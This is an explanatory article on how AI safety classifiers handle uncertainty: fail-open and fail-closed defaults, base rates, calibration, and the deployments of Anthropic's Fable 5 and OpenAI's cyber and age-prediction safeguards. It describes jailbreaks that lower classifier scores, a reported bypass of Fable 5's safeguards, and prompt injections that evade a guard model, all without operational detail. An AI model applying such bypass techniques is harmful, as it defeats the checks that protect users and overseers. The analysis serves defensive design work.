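# Fail-open and fail-closed defaults when a safety classifier is uncertain

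## What failing open and failing closed mean for a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model that estimates whether a request to an AI system, the system's response, or an action the system is about to take is harmful. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents place these classifiers before and after the main model and use their output to help decide whether the user gets the full answer, a reduced one or a refusal. Classifiers can be wrong, and sometimes they are uncertain or stop working. A system's default is what it does when the classifier gives an uncertain verdict or none. The system fails open if it lets the request through in that situation, and fails closed if it withholds the full service.

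### From request to action

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get past the password on a router. An owner who has lost the password and an intruder on somebody else's network might type the same words. The classifier gives the request a score, say 0.37 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Most classifiers now used for this job are themselves language models, known as guard models. A guard model usually predicts a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, *Safety Reconstructed*, 2026).

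The system then compares the score with a threshold, the score at which its action changes. With a single threshold at 0.5, the system allows the router question just as it would allow a question about pancakes. With two thresholds, such as 0.2 and 0.8, the question falls in the ambiguous band between "clearly allow" and "clearly block", where the system applies its default.

A classifier can flag a benign case, which is a false positive, or miss a harmful one, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases missed. To work out what share of flags are correct, an operator needs both rates and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful.

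Take a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 0.5% of the benign ones, which sounds very good. It flags 95 harmful requests and misses 5. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 benign requests. That makes about 5,095 flags, and fewer than 2% of them are correct. The same classifier looks quite different on other mixes of traffic:

| Harmful requests per million | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
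|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |

The bottom row resembles a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign examples. A developer who looked only at such a test would greatly overestimate how often flags are correct in deployment. At the base rate in the top row, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 benign requests for even half of the flags to be correct. A system that refuses every flagged request at that base rate refuses about 5,000 benign requests along with about 95 harmful ones. That may still be the right policy if the harm is grave enough.

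### Missing verdicts, borderline scores and confident mistakes

"Uncertain" covers three situations that call for different handling.

The simplest kind of uncertainty is when the classifier gives no usable verdict. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a tool that screens what developers send to AI coding agents, to prevent leaks of confidential data. The classifier may exceed its time limit (ten seconds by default), its reply may be unreadable or contain a decision value that the program does not recognise, or the network, login or service may fail. PolicyGuard blocks the prompt in all these cases. By contrast, *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) reports that an optional safety check in Google's coding tool Gemini CLI allows the action when the reply is empty or unreadable.

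With no verdict, the system knows nothing about the request beyond the base rate. In the example above, failing closed during an outage turns away 9,999 benign requests for every harmful one it stops. Failing open lets through all 100 harmful requests per million, where a working classifier would have let through 5. (This assumes that the outage has nothing to do with the requests. An attacker who can cause the outage changes the sum.)

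A borderline score gives the system some information about the request, while a missing verdict gives it none. If the classifier's scores track harm at all, requests in the ambiguous band are harmful more often than ordinary traffic, and there are far fewer of them. Failing closed on the band therefore blocks far fewer harmless requests for each harmful one stopped than failing closed during an outage, so an operator can sensibly choose one default for borderline scores and another for missing verdicts.

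The hardest situation is a confident score on out-of-distribution input, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains as any input dissimilar to the training set. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no reason to expect a classifier to be uncertain about such input. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two, so if an airplane has some of those features, the classifier may confidently label it a dog. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard detection method could pick out pictures of dogs. The method, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images, scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The classifier had never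 needed to tell cats from dogs, so its internal features for the two were similar.

Text classifiers also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a test of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. On a curated set of violations, it flagged 85% and wrongly blocked 9% of benign cases. On prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, it flagged 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of benign cases. Because the false-positive rate barely changed, an operator who tracked only complaints about wrongful blocks would not have noticed that the classifier was missing nearly half of the attacks.

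That test used plain safe-or-unsafe verdicts, so it did not measure how confident the classifiers were when they missed. Work by Lek and colleagues suggests that many such errors could be confident ones. They showed prompts to several guard models a few words at a time and tracked the probability of "unsafe". In one example, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the result, and moving it elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict. They also found that the models were very confident when a harmful-looking pattern appeared, even if the pattern was irrelevant. With this overconfidence, requests that ought to score 0.5 come out near 0 or 1, where the fail-open or fail-closed default does not apply.

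A fail-open or fail-closed default applies only when the system can observe a trigger, such as a missing verdict or a score between two thresholds. A confident mistake cannot trigger it, because the system cannot tell from the score alone whether a 0.02 is mistaken or correct. Switching the default from open to closed therefore has no effect on a novel attack that scores 0.02.

A separate model can catch some of these mistakes. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models to estimate when a guard model is wrong and tests them on unseen datasets. The versions that learn from examples in the prompt were on average 15.8 percentage points more accurate than always trusting the guard model. The gain was 25.8 points with a weak guard model, Granite Guardian, and 13.6 with the stronger GPT-OSS. Two of the three methods improved accuracy on 11 of 13 unseen datasets. These results don't contradict Li and colleagues,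 who mainly criticize attempts to detect unfamiliar inputs from the classifier's own features and confidence. But the extra model has false positives and false negatives of its own, and somebody still has to decide how to act on its estimates. It turns some confident mistakes into borderline cases and leaves the rest undetected.

### Locks, railway signals and "fail-safe defaults"

The vocabulary is older than AI, and "fail safe" can be confusing because sources use it in opposite senses. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, uses "fail safe" for a door that is unlocked when the power is off and "fail secure" for one that is locked. *Countermind* (2025), which proposes a security architecture for language models, uses "fail-safe" to mean fail-closed. "Fail open" and "fail closed" are clearer about what happens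 to the request.

Railway signals are designed to fail closed. The US federal *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* of signal systems (eCFR) require safety circuits to follow the "closed circuit principle". Current normally flows through the circuit, and any interruption puts the signal or other device in its most restrictive condition, so a cut wire stops trains. Likewise, a burned-out lamp must not make the signal more permissive than intended.

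In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle, which they credit E. Glaser with suggesting in 1965, is to deny access unless a rule grants it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A flaw in a system that grants explicit permission tends to shut out someone who should have access, and that person soon complains. If the system instead lists who is excluded, a flaw tends to admit someone who should not have access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, now lists "failing open" as a design fault and says it typically comes from wanting to keep a product working at low support cost.

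The principle fits a safety classifier less well. A classifier that looks for harmful requests is a list of exclusions, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. Harmful requests that it doesn't recognise still get through, whatever the default for missing verdicts. Their point that wrongful refusals get noticed is also weaker here. An employee locked out of a file calls the help desk, but a chatbot user who is wrongly refused rarely files a ticket and instead rephrases, retries or leaves, according to *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co. If so, wrongful refusals can also go unnoticed.

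### Closed against which harm?

Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, questions a hidden assumption in the 1975 principle. Denying access is safe if the system's purpose is to give out information, because a person who is refused is no worse off than before asking. It may not be safe if the system controls something. Massacci cites an attack in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta that cut a heating system's internet connection. The heaters rebooted repeatedly to restore the connection, and the heating shut down. Massacci also cites the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, on which the pilots tried and failed to override the anti-stall software of their Boeing 737 Max. In both cases, the machine ended in a state that its software allowed but that was dangerous to the people who depended on it.

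"Closed" is only clear once you name the harm it is meant to prevent. A locked door guards against theft, but in a fire, a door that won't open from the inside is dangerous. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, a US workplace standard, forbids any device on an exit door that could restrict emergency use if the device fails. A good lock can provide both security and a way out. NIH, for example, requires doors to biocontainment areas to stay locked from the outside without power while still meeting the rules for emergency exit.

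The same holds for requests to an AI system. A person in crisis might write to a chatbot about the pills in the house and get a borderline score from a self-harm classifier. A system that fails closed withholds information about doses, which prevents the harm its designers had in mind. But if the refusal also ends the conversation, the person is alone with the pills, and refusing may have been the more dangerous choice. Similarly, a defender might ask for help understanding a flaw in their own company's software. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers who use its cyber-capable models, says that the safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work. A block keeps the model from helping an attacker, but it also leaves the flaw unfixed for longer, perhaps while an attacker with another tool is looking for it.

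*PolicyGuard* gives an example of a sound case for failing closed. It specifies both the harm to be prevented, which is the irreversible exposure of confidential data, and the harm of a false alarm, which is inconvenience to a developer. The two cases above are different because refusing can itself do irreversible damage.

One remedy is to fail closed by default and specify exceptions in advance. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) does this for robots that take orders from a language model. Its gate rejects ordinary actions if a signature is invalid, information is out of date or the checking program crashes. Under a separate policy, designers can pre-authorise a few emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or asking a human for help. A chatbot might similarly be permitted in advance to give a crisis line's number, whatever the classifier's score.

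### Between allowing and blocking

An operator can also choose something milder than a refusal. The usual possibilities are these:

- Warn. The request goes through, and the user or the account holder learns that it looked suspicious.
- Give a limited answer. For the router question, the system could explain how to reset a device to its factory settings and leave out tools for cracking passwords.
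- Fall back, which means answering a flagged request with a less capable model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does for some requests to Claude Fable 5.
- Escalate the case to a slower or more accurate check, automated or human. PolicyGuard has a "review" verdict between "allow" and "block".
- Delay. The system holds an action until somebody approves it, which suits an agent about to change a company's network much better than it suits a person in crisis.

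Under the definitions at the start, a warning counts as failing open because the user still gets the full service. Limited answers and fallback are mild ways of failing closed.

How many people an action affects matters as well as how severe it is. When suspicious traffic to its cyber models passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access. If the developer has given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can restrict only the user responsible, after warnings and human review. Without these identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation because of one person's borderline requests.

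Escalating or delaying a decision only postpones the choice between failing open and failing closed, because the reviewer may be asleep or the second model may be down. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and to fail closed when review is unavailable.

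## How one classifier decides which safeguards apply

Anthropic and OpenAI use classifiers to move people between levels of service. A flag may send a question to a weaker model, restrict an account, or move the account's owner to a version of ChatGPT meant for teenagers. Anthropic's classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 score each request. OpenAI's cybersecurity monitors also score each request, and they keep a record of flags for each account. OpenAI's age prediction scores the account as a whole.

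### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Everyone else's requests pass through classifiers, which at launch covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers).

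According to Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memory as well as what the user types. A user can therefore trigger a flag with a sentence in a document someone else wrote. The classifiers also check the model's output, so they can block an answer partway through.

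In cybersecurity, Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request. Two are "dual use", meaning that the same skill is useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
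| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The line between the two middle rows depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding a flaw that no other model can find. Once many widely available models can find the same flaw, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it.

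Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones slip through, and it calls these blocked requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. Fable 5 therefore fails closed when the classifier is in doubt, and also on many requests when there is little doubt that they are safe.

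A lower threshold leaves a margin for error, so the classifier catches more of the harmful requests that it scores too low. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 0.3, a dangerous request normally scores 0.9, and a jailbreak lowers scores by 0.4. The dangerous request now scores 0.5, so the classifier still blocks it, whereas a threshold of 0.7 would have let it through. A request that normally scores 0.6 drops to 0.2 and gets through, but it was much less likely to do harm.

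Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and said it did so to make the model's other capabilities widely available. In effect, people who work in security and biology put up with more false positives so that everyone else could have the model sooner. Anthropic expected this to frustrate users and accepted it.

### Fallback, visible and hidden

At launch, when the classifiers flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal. It said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

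That figure is an average over all users, so a novelist might never have seen a fallback while a biologist saw one in almost every session. It also combines correct and mistaken flags, so it is not a false-positive rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes one mistaken flag. The day after the launch, its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model. The same question later got a normal answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

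In Anthropic's apps, the switch lasts for the rest of the conversation. The user can go back to Fable 5 at any time, but the flagged message is still in the conversation and may set off the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before retrying. Users who don't want a weaker model to answer can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to reword the message or send it to the other model.

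Developers who build on Fable 5 get a stricter default. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide published on launch day, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain that developers have to request fallback in every call to the model. If they don't, a flagged call returns a refusal. It also returns a refusal if they request fallback but the weaker model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit. The guide warns that retry buttons and sub-agents often construct their own calls and can leave the setting out. The same question might therefore get an answer from Opus in Anthropic's app but a refusal in another company's product because a developer omitted the setting.

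Anthropic initially limited Fable 5's help on one subject without telling the user. If a request seemed to concern the development of frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Fable 5 itself answered, but with measures that made it less effective. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety testing, and estimated that the measures would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were furious. Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to a tool he used for his work.

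Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and promised a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which the company explained its original choice. According to Anthropic, people can probe a visible safeguard by trying variations to see which ones pass, so making it robust enough takes time. A hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which let the company ship quickly with what it described as very few false positives. Anthropic conceded that this was "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should know which safeguards are in place and why.

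The reasoning is sound but incomplete. An Anthropic spokesperson did warn that, after the change, users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. But when a hidden safeguard wrongly flags someone, that person doesn't know to reword the request, report the mistake or use another tool. A researcher testing Fable 5 would record the weakened answer as the model's real ability. Hidden flags also produce few complaints, so a claim of "very few false positives" is hard to check.

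### Two revised classifiers

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. The government acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it failed closed and suspended the models for everybody, including permitted users, for more than two weeks.

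When the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic announced a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, which Anthropic trained the classifier to catch, and doesn't measure how many unknown techniques would succeed. The new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

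Anthropic's tests suggest that the direct security gain was small. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. The bypass had reached into the safety margin but had not exposed any ability unique to a Mythos-class model. Programmers now get more mistaken flags to stop Fable 5 from doing something its fallback model can do. But the new classifier was also part of Anthropic's response to the government's concerns, and both models came back the next day.

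Biology was different because Anthropic had blocked almost the whole subject from the start. Its classifiers had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, but by the time of Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because models had become better at real scientific tasks and it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research.

A slightly wider filter would have been hard to design because someone planning an attack can present the work as ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of legitimate research that can look dangerous. Scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Since the classifier could not yet reliably tell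 legitimate work from dangerous work, Anthropic blocked nearly the whole subject. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its rules for what to block and allow, and spelled out benign uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic announced on August 7 that, in its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

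For every 100 biology fallbacks there used to be, there are now about 15. It isn't clear how many of those 15 are mistakes, or whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rates. Anthropic could have cut fallbacks by raising the old classifier's threshold, but that would also have let through more harmful requests. Retraining can make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which reduces false alarms without necessarily missing more harmful requests. The broad block at launch gave Anthropic time to retrain the classifier.

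### The current rules for Fable, and how to get around a wrong flag

The fallback model now depends on the subject. Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, pass flagged questions about biology or frontier AI development to Opus 5. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked with no fallback.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains the split. Opus 5 is capable enough at hacking to have its own cybersecurity fallbacks, which also lead to Opus 4.8. In biology, Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could create significant risk, so Opus 5 can answer those questions. When Anthropic later released Opus 5.5, which is stronger in biology, it added classifiers similar to Fable 5's and made Opus 5 the fallback there too. A good fallback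 model is thus weak enough in the particular subject and otherwise as useful as possible.

Anthropic's billing rules give a rough indication of where its classifiers make the most mistakes. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request when the subject is biology, distillation or frontier AI development, but not in other categories, which include cybersecurity. A biologist may therefore have to pay for a harmless question that the classifier flags by mistake. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and Anthropic says it applies where false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Mistaken flags are therefore more common in cybersecurity, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

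For an occasional mistake, the remedies are to edit the message, accept the answer from Opus or send a report. Somebody whose daily work sets off the classifiers needs something more durable. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the cybersecurity safeguards for people who prove who they are and what they do. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply with a government ID, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
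- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. The target is two weeks, though reviews have been taking longer.
- Specialized Access is for authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target time.

The programme covers Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so a security researcher whom Fable's classifiers keep flagging has to switch to one of those models to work under looser safeguards. Anthropic runs a similar programme for life science organisations. It warns that users approved through verification may still be blocked from work that their tier allows.

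### OpenAI's cyber safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as OpenAI's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, the level at which a model could remove bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks at scale. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It made this decision before any classifier scored a request.

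The safeguards monitor prompts, the model's outputs and its tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other programs. A fast classifier first flags content related to cybersecurity, with a threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A slower model then sorts the flagged content into categories much like Anthropic's. Low-risk dual use includes education and other legitimate security work. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning. The most serious category is harmful action against someone else's systems, such as stealing credentials or data.

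OpenAI tested the slower model on deliberately difficult examples labelled by cybersecurity experts, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk use. On user prompts, the slower model caught 77.8% of those it should have flagged, and 37.1% of its flags were correct. On the main model's responses, it caught 88.8% of those it should have flagged, and 24.1% of its flags were correct.

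The test concentrated on hard cases, so those rates are a better guide to how the system handles ambiguous cases than ordinary traffic, where they would be alarming. OpenAI says it chose to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible in ambiguous cases, even though this sometimes blocks low-risk use. It also acknowledges that false positives can harm security, because each one adds to the cases awaiting review and can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

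The system rerouted some flagged high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, an older model that was less capable in cybersecurity. Flags also counted towards an account's record, and OpenAI could respond by warning the user, restricting the account's cyber capabilities, or suspending or banning the account. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog, repeated flags could cause the system to reroute every request from an account, including those unrelated to security, until the user verified their identity or the restriction lapsed.

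OpenAI and Anthropic chose different defaults for high-risk dual use. Anthropic set out to block it for all Fable 5 users. OpenAI gave logged-in users access to GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber capabilities by default, subject to monitoring, and required identity checks only from those who used them frequently. OpenAI's system starts open for each account and closes as flags accumulate, which is easier on somebody who asks one strange question than on a security researcher who asks them routinely.

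Mistaken flags soon followed. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* reports that legitimate development work frequently set off the classifier, and it cites dozens of complaints on the GitHub page for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, describes a paying user who noticed on February 12 that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the responding model but gave no reason, so the cause may or may not have been a cybersecurity flag.

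These complaints show that over-flagging happened, but not how often. In *Cyber Safety*, a guidance page for Codex users, OpenAI wrote that it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". The rerouting may have seemed silent to some people because, according to the same page, only a test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice at first. OpenAI promised to add the notice to the other versions within days. Until then, users of those versions could find out about the rerouting by checking the logs.

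### Trusted access, and the move to request-level checks

Some of the uncertainty in cybersecurity would remain even with a much better classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". Like the question about the router password, this request could come from someone with good or bad intentions, and a classifier can't tell which from the words alone.

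Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, adds evidence about the person. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed even more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. Stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing remained prohibited for everyone. A verified identity doesn't prove good intentions, and OpenAI accepts that an attacker might gain trusted access. But an attacker who has provided identity documents is easier to trace, and many won't want to apply.

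OpenAI recognised that many users would not want to go through this. In its guidance for Codex, it said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks "in most cases". With a request-level check, a programmer who is mistakenly flagged for asking about a suspicious log file gets one weaker answer, and the next question goes to the full model. With an account-level check, the same flag counts towards a restriction on everything the programmer does. However, a system that judges every request separately is more likely to miss an attacker who splits a campaign into steps that each look harmless.

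The move was a plan, and OpenAI's rules for developers don't show that it has happened in the API, the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. These rules are separate from those for Codex. As of late November 2026, they still rely mainly on suspending users or whole organisations. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from one group, organisations with "zero data retention", whose data it doesn't store. This is probably because it has less material to review afterwards, so it has more need to stop a suspicious request at once. These organisations can also lose access at the account level.

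Under the API rules, a suspended customer who needs access back within seven days can appeal to OpenAI's support staff. Trusted access has also become more specific. One level, Daybreak Blue, applies only to an approved person or service using a particular model and product in a particular project. A higher level, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval. These restrictions limit the damage if OpenAI approves the wrong person, but a legitimate researcher who passes one review can still be blocked in the next project.

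### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI announced its default for uncertain ages before it had finished the age classifier. In *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025), it promised a system that would estimate whether a ChatGPT user was over or under 18. If OpenAI was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information, it would use the under-18 experience and give adults a way to prove their age. The company said it put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted.

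OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model scores an account using signals such as how long the account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and the age they have stated. OpenAI's current help page also lists the general topics a person talks about. None of these signals is direct evidence of age. For example, a night-shift nurse and a teenager who can't sleep may both be active at three in the morning.

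If the model estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. The account otherwise works normally, so most adults misclassified as minors lose less than they would from a refusal or a suspension. The protective default applies when the score is borderline or information is missing, which presumably includes new accounts with almost no history.

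TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were wrongly given the teen restrictions after the rollout and resented having to give up personal information to remove them. In January, the standard way to remove the restrictions was to take a selfie, which Persona, an outside identity-checking company, used to confirm the person's age. OpenAI said that wrongly classified adults would always have a fast and simple way to confirm their age.

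Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new prediction can move an account to the restricted version, now called ChatGPT for Teens, even after its owner has used the adult version. The user then gets an email and can verify their age at any time. Other adults have to check whether verification is available for their account. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction but never the images. Once somebody has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

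These arrangements deal with adults who get the teen version. The protective default only partly solves the opposite problem, minors who get the adult version. OpenAI's two announcements and its help page give no error rates, so the following example uses invented numbers. It assumes a million accounts, of which 100,000 belong to minors.

| Model's verdict | Minors | Adults | Version they get |
|---|---|---|---|
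| Confident the user is under 18 | 70,000 | 27,000 | Teen |
| Not confident | 20,000 | 63,000 | Depends on the default |
| Confident the user is an adult | 10,000 | 810,000 | Adult |

With the protective default, 90,000 minors and 90,000 adults get the teen version. If OpenAI had chosen the opposite default, 70,000 minors and 27,000 adults would get it. The protective default therefore protects an extra 20,000 minors and inconveniences an extra 63,000 adults. It makes no difference to the 10,000 minors in the bottom row, because the classifier confidently misclassifies them as adults and the default applies only when it is uncertain.

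The model in this example isn't overconfident, since almost 99% of the 820,000 users it classifies as adults with high confidence are adults. It still misses one minor in ten because adults heavily outnumber minors, so a small share of the bottom row is a large share of all minors. Better calibration, which would bring the model's stated confidence closer to how often it is right, wouldn't help these minors much.

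OpenAI could protect some of the minors in the bottom row by requiring more confidence before it treats anyone as an adult. If a stricter threshold moved half of the minors and a tenth of the adults from the bottom row to the middle one, it would protect another 5,000 minors and restrict another 81,000 adults. That is about 16 adults for each minor, compared with about three in the original middle row. Each further step towards catching the remaining minors is likely to restrict more adults per minor than the last.

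Complaints won't reveal which minors the classifier has mistaken for adults, since those minors may be happy with the adult version. To count them, OpenAI would need a sample of accounts whose owners' ages it knew from another source.

There are two other ways to protect a minor whom the model has confidently classified as an adult. The prediction may change as the account builds up history, in which case OpenAI moves the account to the teen version. Parents can also link their account to their teenager's and set restrictions. In September 2025, OpenAI called parental controls the most reliable option for families until age prediction was ready. These controls don't depend on the model's prediction, but they require a parent who knows about the account and links it.

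## Calibrating the risk score and the tiers cut from it

How strict a threshold of 0.9 is depends on how accurate the classifier's scores are. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the requests it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Most guard models are overconfident, so the true share is lower, and it can fall below 0.1% if harmful requests are much rarer in deployment than in the training data. Many operators also divide the scores into risk tiers, such as "low", "medium" and "high", and attach a safeguard to each. Errors in the scores carry over into the tiers. Vendors of safety classifiers also differ on what their tiers measure.

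### Measuring overconfidence and reducing it

To check calibration, a developer runs the classifier on requests that people have labelled and sorts its verdicts into bins by confidence. Confidence means the probability the classifier assigns to its own verdict, so a risk score of 0.02 is a "safe" verdict with 98% confidence. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct verdicts in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Points lie on the diagonal where the two match and below it where the classifier is overconfident.

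The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a guard model gives 1,000 verdicts. It is 98% confident in 800 of them and gets 88% of those right. It is 80% confident in another 150 and gets 70% right, and 60% confident in the last 50 and gets 56% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10, 10 and 4 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 4, or 9.7 points.

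The usual remedy is temperature scaling. A guard model first computes a raw score for each of the words "unsafe" and "safe", here u and s, and then converts the two into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides both raw scores by the same number T before the conversion:

P(unsafe) = exp(u/T) / (exp(u/T) + exp(s/T))

Setting T above 1 moves every probability closer to 0.5. A score of 0.98 becomes 0.81 with T = 2.7 and 0.61 with T = 9. The developer tries different values of T on labelled data and keeps the one that makes the correct labels most probable.

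No value of T moves a score across 0.5, so a system whose only threshold is 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. A system with two thresholds may behave very differently. If the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8 and T is 9, a request needs an original score above 0.999996 to remain clearly harmful, or below 0.000004 to remain clearly safe. Everything else falls into the ambiguous band, where the default applies. The default then covers some requests that the classifier had confidently misjudged, which is an improvement, but it also covers many that the classifier had judged correctly. An operator who recalibrates a classifier therefore has to choose the thresholds again.

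### Guard models from 2024 to 2026

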